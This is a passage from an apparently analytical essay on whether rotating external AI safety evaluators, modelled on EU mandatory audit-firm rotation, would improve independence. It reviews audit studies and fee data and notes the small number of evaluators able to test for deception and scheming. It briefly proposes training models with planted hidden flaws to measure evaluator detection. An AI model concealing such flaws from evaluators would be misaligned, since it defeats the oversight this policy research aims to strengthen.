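The best term also depends on how quickly familiarity reduces the chance of reporting. If that chance fell by five percentage points a year, the slow learner's best term would drop from ten years to six. If it didn't fall at all, any limit would do harm.

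Nobody appears to have measured how quickly AI evaluators learn or how quickly they become too trusting. How quickly they learn probably depends more on their access than on how long they have served. An embedded team like Apollo Research's at OpenAI could learn faster than an outside team, but could also become too trusting sooner. Developers replace their models so often that some of what both teams learn will soon be out of date. A single term in years could therefore be too long for one evaluator and too short for another.

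### Fresh eyes and a successor's scrutiny

Rotation might also help uncover faults, because someone who repeats the same checks every year can keep missing the same problem. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024), which covers 128 studies, describes the hope that a newcomer will notice problems hidden by a stale routine or too much confidence in earlier work. Lennox expects a bigger effect from changing the whole audit team than from changing only the partner in charge, since junior staff do much of the work and can also grow too trusting.

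The evidence from auditing is mixed. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz found little support for a fresh-look benefit when US audit partners changed. Singer and Zhang studied audit firms and found a benefit only within the first ten years of a relationship, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2018).

In AI evaluation, a fresh look would probably be most useful for examining what stays the same from one model to the next, such as the developer's safety framework, its internal tests and the evaluator's own methods. A new team that inherited the old tasks and grading model would also inherit their blind spots.

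Departing auditors may work harder in their final year because they know a successor will examine their work. Florio adds that a partner from a new firm is freer to object to the old firm's judgements than a colleague of the departing partner would be. But Lennox warns of a "lame duck" year, in which the departing team makes less effort and its firm moves the best people to clients it can keep. He concludes that theory alone can't settle which effect is stronger.

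To scrutinize its predecessor's work on a closed AI model, a new evaluator would need the old test records and, ideally, the old checkpoint, so that it could rerun disputed tests. But a confidentiality agreement could prevent the departing evaluator from sharing the records, and only the developer could supply the checkpoint. Without the records and checkpoint, the departing evaluator would have little to fear from the new evaluator's scrutiny.

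### Evaluators who take no fee

The auditor in DeAngelo's model wants to keep earning fees, but METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. For a non-profit like METR, q would have to represent the value of continued access to the developer's models, which gives an evaluator free compute, research material and standing with funders and governments. An organisation that exists to study the most advanced models might fear losing that access more than an audit firm fears losing one client.

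Rotation removes the fear of losing access only if access really ends, or if the developer can no longer decide whether it continues. Suppose 40% of the value of access comes from research collaborations and early access to models, which would continue after another evaluator took over the formal evaluation. The first evaluator's stake would then be 3.6 instead of zero after year 10, and 6.9 instead of 5.5 after year 1. Ending the collaborations and early access as well would remove the remaining stake but also stop useful research.

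A non-profit also has fewer other clients to lose if it is caught protecting one. If three developers gave an evaluator equally valuable access, and it would lose all three if exposed, it would gain by hiding one developer's fault whenever the chance of exposure was below a third. Developers might not even withdraw access after an exposure, because they could be happy to work with a lenient evaluator. In Summer's model, lenders charge the client of a discredited auditor more interest, but AI developers face no equally direct penalty.

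Donors might supply the missing discipline, because a non-profit caught hiding a danger could lose its grants. A limit on its time with each developer wouldn't reduce the value of those grants. Rotation would then weaken the developer's threat while preserving much of the evaluator's reason to protect its reputation, unlike in the example of the audit firm with ten clients.

Summer's objection to rotation also applies less strongly to AI evaluation. He says his argument matters when outsiders can learn whether an auditor is trustworthy and firms compete so hard for new clients that the later rent becomes important to them. A loan default is public, but a mistaken assurance that a model couldn't help someone build a weapon might never come to light, particularly if the developer had redacted the evidence. Evaluators who charge nothing don't compete on price, and few organisations can do the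 work.

On independence alone, the theoretical case for a limited term is somewhat stronger for non-profit evaluators than for audit firms. But non-profits find it harder to bear the cost of learning about a new developer. An audit firm can recover that cost from later fees, whereas a non-profit must ask its donors to pay it each time, and a short term gives the donors less research in return.

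## Did compulsory rotation improve company audits in the EU?

The evidence so far does not show that compulsory rotation made EU audits better. A new audit firm concentrates on different parts of the accounts from its predecessor. But researchers have not established that this makes the accounts more reliable, and some have found them less reliable in the new firm's first few years. Much of this evidence comes from Italy, which passed a rotation law in 1975, because the EU-wide rule is recent and few studies have examined it.

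### The rule and its exceptions

The European Union adopted Regulation 537/2014 after the financial crisis raised doubts about auditors. Under Article 17, an audit firm may serve the same listed company, bank or insurer for at most ten years in a row. Neither the firm nor other members of its network within the EU may then audit that client for four years. Member states may extend the limit to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender after the first ten, or to 24 if it then appoints a second firm and the two produce a joint report. In exceptional cases, a regulator can add up to two more years. The partners in charge of the audit must change after seven years.

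Under the regulation, an audit firm can't reset its tenure by merging, because the count includes years served by any firm it has bought or merged with. Under guidelines from the CEAOB, the committee of national audit supervisors, a break of less than four years doesn't reset it either. Article 18 of the regulation requires the departing firm to give its successor access to its earlier detailed reports to the client and to whatever it sent to regulators.

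The rule has applied since 17 June 2016, but companies with the longest auditor relationships got extra time. If an audit firm had already served for 20 years or more in June 2014, the company could renew its appointment until June 2020. If the firm had served for 11 to 19 years, the company could renew until June 2023 (de Jong, Hijink and in ’t Veld, 2020, *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies*). The rule therefore put no pressure on many companies to change auditors during its first years.

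National limits also vary widely. Florio lists a fixed nine-year term in Italy, a seven-year limit in Bulgaria and a five-year limit that Poland introduced in 2017. The Netherlands kept the ten-year limit but allows no extension. A company in a country with the tender option could keep its auditor four times as long as a Polish company could under the 2017 limit. Studies that treat the EU as having one rule average over these differences.

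### Countries that changed course

Spain adopted rotation in 1989 and dropped it in the mid-1990s. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, reports that no company had reached the limit by then. The Czech Republic and Greece also abandoned early versions. Outside Europe, South Korea required rotation from 2006 to 2010 and Indonesia from 2002 to 2015. Florio reports that studies in both countries found audits were worse under the rule and better after its repeal. These findings are some of the most direct evidence against rotation.

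In 2011 the United States' Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors, asked for comments on requiring companies to rotate audit firms. It received 684 letters, most of which opposed the idea. The House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid such a rule. That bill never became law, but the board dropped the project early in 2014.

In 2017, South Africa's regulator announced a ten-year limit on keeping the same auditor, to begin in 2023. The country's Supreme Court of Appeal struck it down in May 2023, weeks after it took effect, because the regulator had no power to impose it. By then some companies had changed auditors. Florio describes interviews in which the chairs of their audit committees (the directors who oversee the audit) said that the fresh perspective had been more useful, and the loss of knowledge less harmful, than they expected.

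Germany tightened its rotation rule after Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020, having admitted that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. Since July 2021, German law has barred listed companies from extending an audit firm's term beyond ten years and has limited audit partners to five years instead of seven. But EY had audited Wirecard for about a decade, so a strict ten-year limit would have made Wirecard replace EY only around the time the fraud came to light.

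### Italy's nine-year terms

Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, because an audit that missed a fraud looks much like one that had no fraud to find. So they examine the published accounts for signs that managers made the results look better than they were and the auditor allowed it. They usually look at accruals, the part of reported profit that has not yet turned into cash, such as sales that customers haven't paid for. Accruals are easy to manipulate because they depend on judgement.

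One common measure starts from working capital, roughly stock and unpaid customer bills minus what the company owes its suppliers. It assumes that working capital should grow in line with sales. If WC is working capital, S is sales and t is the year, abnormal accruals are:

WCₜ − WCₜ₋₁ × (Sₜ / Sₜ₋₁)

Suppose a company had working capital of €20 million on sales of €100 million, and its sales then rose to €110 million. The formula predicts working capital of €22 million. If the accounts show €25 million, the abnormal part is €3 million, or 2.7% of sales. Managers may have booked income too early, or a large customer may have paid late.

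Cameran and colleagues applied this measure to 1,184 sets of annual accounts from 171 Italian listed companies between 1985 and 2004. In those years an Italian auditor served a three-year term that the client could renew twice. The researchers expected auditors to be strictest in the third term, when they had no renewal left to lose, as DeAngelo's theory suggests. Abnormal accruals were lower in the third term than in the first, by an average of 1.2% of sales. Companies also recognised losses sooner, and share prices followed reported profits more closely.

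Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015) reached the opposite conclusion in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, finding that Italy's experience did not support the rule. Incoming auditors worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year, yet the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. Outgoing auditors did not reduce their effort. Rotation also raised costs. Zanella's article for Bocconi University, *The Dark Side of the Audit Firm Rotation Rule*, reports the researchers' warning that the harm could be greater in a large market such as the United States.

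The two studies, which share an author, found a similar pattern, with weaker accounts early in an auditor's time with a client and stronger ones later. Rotation may have caused the improvement by making auditors stricter as their time ran out. But auditors may instead have improved because they had learned the business, in which case rotation does harm, because every nine years the company gets a new auditor who has to learn it again. The data cannot separate these explanations, as *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) points out.

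The timing is weak evidence about which explanation is right. Learning should bring its largest gains early, whereas auditors lose the hope of renewal only at the start of year seven. In the simple averages from 1985 to 2004, the first and second terms barely differed, while the third was clearly lower than the first, which favours the incentive explanation. In the 2015 study, however, the improvement came after year three, which looks more like learning. Both effects could easily be real, and neither study shows how good Italian audits would have been without any limit.

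Disciplinary records measure bad auditing more directly than accruals do, because they don't require inferring managers' intentions. Italy's stock market regulator, Consob, suspended audit partners whom it suspected of applying the standards badly. In their study of accruals, Cameran and colleagues cite earlier work showing that 58% of these penalties concerned auditors in their first three years with a client, whereas about 39% of the accounts in their own sample came from those first three years. The comparison is rough, since the two figures cover different sets of companies and suspensions were rare, but it suggests that auditors who are new to a client make more than their share of serious mistakes.

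In 2006 Italy replaced the three renewable terms with a single nine-year appointment and began to require a new partner after six years. Horton and colleagues studied 227 companies under this system up to 2012, with 76 compulsory changes of audit firm and 74 of the partner alone. In years when the partner changed, three measures of suspicious accounting were 26% to 36% below their averages. A change of firm, which always brings a new partner, added no improvement beyond this and worsened one measure. They also studied 63 compulsory changes of firm between 1993 and 2004, before the partner rule, and found no benefit, although one measure improved when they pooled the two periods.

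This is the strongest evidence that changing the firm does little to improve the accounts, but it only compares years in which the auditor changed with years in which it did not, all under the same rule. If the prospect of a rival's inspection makes auditors more careful throughout their nine years, the accounts improve in both sets of years and the comparison misses the effect. Horton and colleagues themselves raise a version of this problem when they suggest that new partners may do better only because they know another firm will eventually take over.

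### The Netherlands and the first EU-wide results

Dutch companies began changing audit firms before the EU required it. The Netherlands adopted an eight-year limit in 2012 but replaced it with the EU rule in 2015, before the Dutch limit had applied. De Jong and colleagues found that 74 of 114 Dutch listed companies changed audit firm at least once between the 2012 and 2016 financial years.

The study tested whether rotation was linked to seven possible signs of a strict auditor, including qualified opinions, late accounts and changes in accounting methods. Six showed no statistical link. The seventh, a profit warning or asset write-down, was less common in the outgoing audit firm's last year, with an estimated probability of about 7%, compared with 17% in an ordinary year. Departing auditors may have stopped pressing their clients. But companies also issue profit warnings because business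 is bad, and a single link among seven could be chance.

De Jong and colleagues also report a higher probability of errors in first-year audits, but they base this on a survey rather than a count of errors. Of about 170 people who answered the question, 57% thought the risk of deficiencies was higher in the first year and 18% disagreed. Auditors were heavily represented in the survey, and they have a reason to stress the dangers of a rule that takes away their clients.

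The audit reports give somewhat better evidence. In 17 of the first-year audits in the study (23%), the auditor's report listed its newness to the company among the key audit matters. An auditor gains little by telling shareholders that it doesn't yet know the company well, so these statements probably reflect a real difficulty, though they don't show that the auditor failed to overcome it.

Despite these worries, 66% of respondents wanted some limit on an auditor's tenure. 61% said that the regulation as a whole strengthened independence, but only 39% said that it improved audit quality, and 35% said that it did not. Respondents therefore seem to support rotation more because it prevents long relationships between auditors and companies than because it improves audits. Their answers about independence were not entirely consistent, however, since only 27% thought that auditors were more independent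 in the first year after a change.

*Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?* (Federsel, 2024) provides evidence from across the EU. The EU reform that introduced rotation also requires auditors to publish their "key audit matters", the issues that demanded most of their attention. These might include the value of a recent acquisition or when a company counts a long contract as income. Federsel compared companies' key audit matters from year to year, using 6,103 annual observations of non-financial companies in 29 European countries between 2018 and 2022.

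The list of topics changed considerably when the audit firm changed, but barely when only the partner did. This was true of both compulsory and voluntary changes, and the effect appeared only in the year of the change. Federsel suggests that audit firms standardise their work so much that a new partner has little room to depart from the firm's approach.

This result can be consistent with the Italian finding that changing the audit firm adds no benefit beyond changing the partner, because the two studies measured different things. Federsel measured which areas auditors focused on, and Horton and colleagues measured the quality of the resulting accounts. A new firm may examine fresh areas and find nothing wrong in them. It may also drop an old topic that still deserved attention, or list different matters only because its template differs. Federsel's study is good evidence that firm rotation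 produces a fresh look, but it provides no evidence that auditors catch more errors as a result.

There is still no comparison of audit quality in the EU before and after 2016. Florio found none published by late 2022. Such a study would be hard to do well even now, because the reform introduced rotation, key audit matters and new limits on the other services auditors could provide at the same time. The longest-serving auditors also left around the time of the pandemic, which itself disrupted companies' accounts.

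### Why the studies disagree

Florio classified 128 studies of firm or partner rotation by their overall verdict and found 43 in favour, 41 against, 33 neutral and 11 mixed. Of the 92 on audit quality, 32 found an improvement and 29 found harm. These nearly even totals combine studies that were not all testing the same thing.

Many of the studies did not observe compulsory rotation. Of the 80 that dealt only with the rotation of audit firms, 52 came from countries that had never required it, and 26 of those were American. Most of the American studies used the length of voluntary relationships between companies and their auditors as a substitute for rotation. Longer relationships usually went with better accounts in these studies. According to Cameran and colleagues, two of them also linked short relationships with more fraud and fewer warnings before a bankruptcy.

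Voluntary changes are a poor guide to compulsory ones because companies in financial trouble have more cause to change auditors than sound companies do. A troubled company may dismiss an auditor who asks awkward questions, or the auditor may resign. New auditors therefore inherit more than their share of troubled clients, which makes them look worse than they are, and long relationships would be associated with good accounts even if tenure had no effect.

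Some researchers tried to avoid this problem by studying the former clients of Arthur Andersen, which had to find a new auditor when the firm collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. But the studies reached conflicting results, and the new auditors had an unusual reason to be careful because they saw Andersen's old work as a legal risk.

Florio found that firm rotation had better results where the law required it. She includes Italy among the countries where no study of accounts under such a law found harm. That is hard to reconcile with the 2015 Italian study, whose summary reports lower-quality earnings after a change of firm. Indonesia and South Korea also required rotation and had poor results. Her broader point about American tenure studies still holds, but a count of studies for and against rotation depends heavily on how the reviewer reads each paper.

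Florio describes the Spanish evidence that rotation improved independence as compelling, but Spain's law never forced any company to change auditor. At most, those studies measured how auditors behaved when they expected a limit on their tenure. That is useful because rotation is supposed to work partly through this expectation, but it leaves out the effects of a new auditor taking over.

Studies also disagree because they measure audit quality differently. Those based on accruals often treat cautious accounts as good ones, although a company that understates its profits also misleads its investors. Cameran and colleagues distinguished abnormal accruals that raised profits from those that lowered them, while the main tests by Horton and colleagues counted any large deviation as bad. The same change of auditor could therefore look like an improvement on one measure and make no difference on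 the other.

Other studies measure what people believe about audits, rather than the audits themselves. Ewelt-Knauer and colleagues reviewed the research for ICAS, the Scottish accountants' professional body. They found some evidence that rotation made auditors look more independent, but most research did not find that it made them more independent in fact. Even the gain in appearance is uncertain. Florio cites experiments with bankers and investors in Austria, Germany and the United States in which rotating firms made auditors look no more independent than rotating partners did. In Italy, Horton and colleagues found that investors gave less weight to reported profits in years when the audit firm changed, but this effect disappeared when the researchers compared only the year of the change with the year before it.

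Research doesn't establish ten years as the right limit either. Horton and colleagues describe it as a weakened version of an earlier proposal for six years, while the Dutch had chosen eight and Italy nine. Studies of tenure disagree on when, or whether, audits begin to deteriorate. Cameran and colleagues mention one from Taiwan in which accounts worsened once the relationship passed five years, and another study in which long tenure did no damage. Ten years looks like a political compromise that happened to fall within a wide range of plausible limits.

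### What could apply to AI evaluators

The difficulty of the first year would partly carry over to AI evaluation. The Dutch auditors who listed their own newness as a key matter most often mentioned the need to learn about the company and its controls, and a new AI evaluator would have just as much to learn about a developer. Twelve of the 17 reports also mentioned checking the opening balance, the figures carried over from the previous year, which can contain old errors. A new AI evaluator would usually not have this problem, because a test of a new model usually starts from scratch. But if a safety argument relies on comparison with earlier models, the new evaluator would need to trust its predecessor's results.

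The length of the EU's term depends much more on the fact that accounts are audited once a year. An audit firm that serves ten years completes ten audits of a business that usually changes slowly. An evaluator that tested four models a year for one developer would reach its tenth test in two and a half years. A ten-year limit would come far too late if trust builds up with each piece of shared work, but the number of tests would matter less if trust depends on how long the same people have known each other. The audit studies can't separate these two effects, because auditors complete one audit each year.

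Federsel's finding is probably the one that applies best to AI evaluation. Auditors and AI evaluators both have limited time and must choose what to examine, and organisations develop habits in making that choice that outlast any one employee. A new evaluator would probably choose some different risks and tasks. The gain might be smaller than in auditing, since evaluators already have to revise their tests as models gain new capabilities. It might also fade quickly, as it did among Europe's auditors.

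Italian auditors were stricter in their third and final term, but this finding applies to AI evaluators only under narrow conditions. The auditors knew in advance when they would have to leave, and until then the client decided whether to renew them. An evaluator that is invited for one evaluation at a time has no final term. The Italian measure of strictness also has no real equivalent in AI evaluation, because auditors can press managers to correct the accounts before publication, whereas an AI evaluator mostly reports on a model that already exists.

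Anyone who wanted to study rotation among AI evaluators would need different measures. The counterparts below are suggestions.

| Measure used for audits | Main weakness | Possible counterpart for AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals | Ordinary business changes also produce them | None |
| Share prices' response to profits | Reflects investors' beliefs, not the audit itself | Whether governments and customers act on a report |
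| Changes in key audit matters | New topics may be no better than old ones | Changes in the risks and tasks an evaluator chooses |
| Penalties against auditors | Rare, and limited to what the regulator notices | None until a regulator inspects evaluators |
| Fraud or bankruptcy without a warning | Rare, and may take years to emerge | Dangerous behaviour after release that the tests missed |
| Surveys | Respondents may have a stake in the answer | Surveys of evaluators, developers and officials |

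AI evaluation also allows a test that would be very hard to run on a real company. A developer could train a model to have a known hidden flaw and give copies to a new evaluator and a long-serving one. Repeating the test enough times would show how the chance of finding a fault changes with tenure, which audit researchers have had to infer from accruals. The test would reveal much less about whether evaluators report what they find, because a developer has no reason to want a planted flaw kept quiet.

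## What did rotation do to audit fees and to the choice of auditor?

Rotation made EU companies change audit firms more often, and the new firm usually charged less at first. But rotation did little to widen the choice of auditor for the largest companies, which mostly moved between the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). This matters for independence because a company that must drop its auditor needs a qualified replacement. AI evaluation has far fewer qualified organisations than auditing, and for some tests perhaps only one.

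### Did the Big Four lose ground?

EU lawmakers wanted the 2014 reform to weaken the Big Four's dominance as well as protect independence. The European Commission's *Joint Report on developments in the EU market for statutory audit services* (2024) suggests they had some success. The Big Four did 59% of the audits of public-interest entities (mainly listed companies, banks and insurers) in 2021, down from 70% in 2018. Their share of the revenue from those audits fell less, from 92% to 86%.

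The Commission attributes part of the fall in the Big Four's revenue share to Britain's departure from the EU. The 2018 figures include Britain, while the 2021 figures leave it out and add Norway. If the Big Four had a larger share in Britain than elsewhere, dropping Britain would lower their overall share even if no company changed auditor.

Britain's removal from the data probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Even if the Big Four had done every British audit in 2018, Britain would have needed 27% of all the audits in the data to produce the fall from 70% to 59%, and 43% of the revenue to produce the fall in revenue share. Both figures look too high for one country out of 28. Norway can't explain the fall either, because the Big Four do more than 80% of the audits there.

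Listed companies also fell from 44% to 37% of public-interest entities, while the total number of audits grew by 11%. If the additional clients were mostly small, smaller audit firms could have gained share without winning any listed companies from the Big Four.

Maca and Tirdea Predoaia (2025), in *Audit Market Concentration for Listed Entities in the European Union*, avoided this problem by studying only listed companies, from 2012 to 2023. Firms outside the Big Four gained clients but not a larger share of total audit fees, either because they attracted small companies or because they charged less. The United States, where rotation is not compulsory, has a similar gap between share of audits and share of fees. According to *Competition in the Audit Market*, the Big Four did 67% of audits of US listed companies in 2010 and collected over 94% of the fees.

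A before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without the rule. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment*, a 2026 seminar paper by Sean Ennis, therefore uses three comparison groups:

- **Unlisted companies:** the rule does not require them to rotate.
- **The United States:** it never adopted compulsory rotation.
- **Italy:** rotation was already compulsory, so the EU rule changed much less there.

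If rotation reduced concentration, the Big Four's dominance should have weakened more among the companies newly subject to the rule than in these comparison groups. Ennis estimates that the reduction was "limited or absent". Each comparison has weaknesses. For example, the same audit firms serve listed and unlisted companies, so a change in one market could affect the other. But the weaknesses differ, so the result is more convincing than if it relied on only one comparison.

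Strict national rules may have had more effect than flexible ones. Willekens, Dekeyser and Simac (2019), in *EU Statutory Audit Reform*, found that concentration across the EU stayed fairly constant in the first years after the reform. The Big Four's share fell in countries that allowed little or no extension of the ten-year limit, especially among banks and insurers, but there was no substantial change in countries with more flexible rules.

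Concentration in the stricter countries also fell as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. But the index can fall without a new firm entering. Four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% score 3,000, while the same four with 25% each score 2,500. The large firms' shares became more equal in those countries, so the fall in the index probably overstates how much choice companies gained. Under both kinds of rule, most companies that changed auditor chose another firm of the same type.

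### A discount, then an increase

*Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation* examines the audit fees paid by Spanish listed companies from 2011 to 2018, a period with 76 changes of audit firm, about 13 of them compulsory. Among changes in 2015–18, the average fee fell 15%, from €4.6 million in the old firm's last year to €3.9 million in the new firm's first. Among changes in 2011–14, before the reform, it fell 20%. In both periods the new firm raised its fee by about a tenth in the second year, which still left it below what the old firm had charged.

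A few very large banks dominate those averages, so the researchers also compared non-financial companies, adjusting for size, debt and other characteristics. In this comparison, fees were about 45% lower after a compulsory change and 27% lower after a voluntary one. The researchers concluded that compulsory changes brought bigger discounts, but the evidence is weak because this part of the study included only 12 compulsory changes and the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

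The incoming auditors in the 2015 Italian study charged 16% less even though a first audit took them 17% more hours, so they earned about 28% less per hour. DeAngelo's theory predicts low opening bids from firms that expect to recover the loss later. A ten-year term leaves time for that, but a two-year term might not, and bidders would then have to charge more at the start or do less work.

Audit firms lost another way to recover the discount. When Spanish companies changed auditor in 2015–18, the average amount they paid their auditor for other services, such as tax advice, fell by 64%, from €749,000 to €271,000. It had barely changed when companies switched auditor in 2011–14. The reform also restricted these services, so rotation alone probably did not cause the drop.

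Willekens and colleagues found that average audit costs across the EU rose modestly after the reform, because audits took more hours and multinational groups became more complicated to audit. This is compatible with the Spanish discounts, since most companies don't change auditor in any given year.

Audit fees also exclude some of the cost of changing auditors. Every bidding firm must prepare a proposal, although only one wins the work, and the company's directors must spend time comparing the proposals.

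### How companies ran their tenders

National regulators sent questionnaires to 1,506 audit committees. About 60% replied, and 19% of those had appointed a new auditor. According to the European Commission, 90% of the companies that held a tender invited at least two firms, six percentage points more than in 2018.

However, only 13% of committees made the tender documents public. The other 87% sent them to firms they had selected, and a quarter of these committees selected only the Big Four. EU law prohibits tenders from shutting out firms that earn little from auditing public-interest entities, but 35% of committees did not specifically consider this requirement.

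Of the committees that had changed auditor, 12% rated the effect of rotation as positive and 22% as neutral. Another 51% said it was too early to tell or that they had made no assessment. The Commission does not say how the remaining 15% answered. These figures show little enthusiasm for rotation among the directors who choose auditors, but not that most of them thought it had failed.

### Why large companies have so few options

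A bank that operates in thirty countries needs an auditor with staff in most of them, which usually means one of the Big Four. When its current auditor reaches the tenure limit, three candidates remain. If one of them provides the bank with services that an auditor may not provide, and another lacks enough specialists in the bank's business, the bank has only one candidate.

Conflicts of this kind are common because audit firms do so much other work. Firms that audit public-interest entities earn 56% of their turnover from non-audit services to companies they don't audit. Not all of these services disqualify a firm, and a company that plans ahead can end a disqualifying contract in time to make the firm eligible.

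The reform removed one artificial barrier to hiring smaller firms. Tysiac reports in *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* that it banned loan agreements that require a Big Four auditor. But a smaller firm can't quickly acquire offices and specialists around the world. Excluding Britain, the number of firms auditing public-interest entities fell from 1,090 in 2018 to 1,008 in 2021. The Delors Centre proposes requiring these entities to give part of the audit to a smaller firm, which would later become a joint auditor. Smaller firms would then gain experience before they had to replace a large one.

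### How many organisations can test a frontier model?

The shortage is worse in AI evaluation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 2026, lists outside testers of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but none for the other five developers it covers. The table combines this list with organisations named by Brundage and colleagues and in the institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

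| Kind of test | Clearly active | Possible additions | Clearly active outside government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | SecureBio, AISI, CAISI | Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | 1 |
| Cyberattacks | Irregular, AISI, CAISI | Dreadnode, Vaultis | 1 |
| Deception and scheming | Apollo Research, AISI | METR, Transluce | 1 |
| Automation of AI research | METR | None identified | 1 |
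| Resistance to misuse | AISI, CAISI, Scale AI, HandshakeAI, FAR.AI, Gray Swan, Haize Labs | None identified | 5 |

These counts are probably somewhat low, because developers don't always name their testers and some capable groups may never have had access. The last column matters because a developer can't hire a government institute the way it would hire a firm. Independence rules would shorten the list further. For example, Scale AI tested Meta's Muse Spark model, although Meta owns nearly half of Scale.

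The same few organisations also serve several developers. Apollo has tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Irregular has worked for OpenAI and Meta, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* describes it as Anthropic's evaluation partner too. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations from 75 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations internally, and the same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly. In such a market, rotation would often mean developers swapping evaluators with one another.

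These organisations also have few staff to spare. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. They estimated that METR had about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. At that size, the six people Apollo assigned to its OpenAI pilot would be about a third of its workforce. They concluded that evaluators could not immediately meet demand if every developer wanted the most rigorous audits, although broad coverage at lower levels was probably achievable.

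New evaluators face high costs. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a sufficiently hard cyber test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing began.

Demand will also grow when Illinois's audit requirement takes effect in 2028. Accounting firms could do much of that compliance work, and Deloitte has already helped Meta with biosecurity. But these firms also sell consulting, so they could bring the auditing industry's conflicts of interest with them.

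### What a ban on reappointment does in a small market

Suppose each qualified evaluator independently has a 30% chance of being unavailable when a developer needs one, because it is busy or has a conflict of interest. The table shows the risk that the developer finds no evaluator, with and without a rule that excludes its current one.

| Qualified evaluators | Nobody available, reappointment allowed | Nobody available, reappointment banned |
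|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100% |
| 2 | 9% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 2.7% |

The ban in effect removes one evaluator from the market. This would hardly affect the developer in a market of four evaluators, but in a market of two the developer would fail to find an evaluator almost a third of the time.

The length of the ban also matters. If each evaluator serves for T years and must then stay away for C years, a developer needs at least this many to avoid a gap:

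1 + C/T, with C/T rounded up to a whole number

Under the EU's ten-year term and four-year break, a company needs only two audit firms. If AI evaluators served two-year terms with the same break, a developer would need three. With only two, the first would serve in years 1 and 2 and the second in years 3 and 4, but neither could serve in years 5 and 6, so the developer would have no eligible evaluator for a third of the time.

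Shortening the break to two years would close the gap, but the same two evaluators would then alternate indefinitely. Each would know the other would soon review its work, which could encourage both to be lenient. If METR is the only outside organisation able to test how far a model can automate AI research, any ban on reappointing it would stop those tests.

A ban would also change who has bargaining power. Audit firms in Spain offered discounts because they were competing for clients, but the only eligible successor would have no competitor and could charge more. A non-profit could instead demand longer access and narrower redaction rights, which would help its independence. However, a developer that disliked those terms might let the search fail and rely on the exception in the EU's code of practice.

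## Is it enough to rotate people and keep the organisation?

A developer with only one qualified evaluator could keep that organisation and ask it to send different people. The organisation would retain its methods, records and contract, while anyone who had grown too trusting would leave. Auditing gives this idea some support, since audits improved around a change of partner in Italy and China, though apparently not in the United States. But changing the staff doesn't remove the organisation's need to stay on good terms with the developer, and METR has acknowledged that this need affected how it drafted a report on OpenAI.

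### When only the partner changes

The lead partner runs an audit and is responsible for its conclusions. EU law limits that partner to seven years with one client. US rules set the limit at five years but do not limit how long the firm can keep the client.

A new partner from the same firm inherits its methods, its files on the client and most of the audit team. Horton and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that this makes errors of judgement less likely than after a change of firm. The firm also has no opening discount to recover, because it already has the client. But the new partner often comes from the existing team and may share its blind spots.

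Departing partners can also become more careful because they don't want their successor to discover their mistakes. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) called this the "embarrassment effect". They studied audit adjustments in China, the corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts, and found that these were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first.

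This is more direct evidence than abnormal accruals, because an adjustment is something the auditor did. Companies' draft accounts might have become worse in those two years, but it would be odd if that happened just when a rule required the partner to leave. The result is weaker evidence about the years in between, when nobody is about to take over.

In Italy, company accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation in years when the audit partner changed, and in some comparisons investors also gave reported profits more weight. Gipper and colleagues found no comparable improvement in the United States.

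The two countries' rules might explain this, since an Italian partner knew that a rival firm would eventually inspect the work, while an American partner's firm could keep the client indefinitely. Correcting a colleague's old mistake can damage the firm's reputation and annoy the client, so a new partner at a firm that expects to stay may prefer to leave it alone. Horton and colleagues therefore suggest that partner rotation might work only when firms must also rotate. They couldn't test this, because Italy never required partner rotation alone. The Chinese result is evidence against it, since those partners were worried about what a colleague would find.

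### A partner with two years left

Limits on the partner and the firm can also interfere with each other. Italy now allows an audit firm nine years and a partner seven, so a first partner who serves the full term leaves only two years for the next. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* found that audits were worse under the partner with the shorter period. The researchers had expected this partner to put less effort into learning about the client because there were fewer years to benefit from it. They also expected the first partner to pass on too little unwritten knowledge and the second to provide too little scrutiny.

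Suppose that learning a client's business takes 2 units of effort and is worth 0.5 units in every later year, with each year's delay reducing that value by a tenth. The effort is worthwhile for a partner in the first of seven years, who would get back 2.1 units, but not for a partner in the first of two years, who would get back only 0.45.

The standard EU limits of ten years for the firm and seven for the partner can create the same problem, because they leave three years after the first partner's full term. Germany's limits of ten and five years avoid it by allowing two full partner terms. A firm can also avoid it by changing partners early, for example after five of Italy's nine years. The Italian finding is therefore a warning against badly matched limits more than against partner rotation itself.

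AI evaluators could run into this much sooner. If Apollo Research replaced a team member halfway through its four-month pilot at OpenAI, the newcomer would have two months to both learn the systems and use that knowledge.

### Nuclear and bank inspectors

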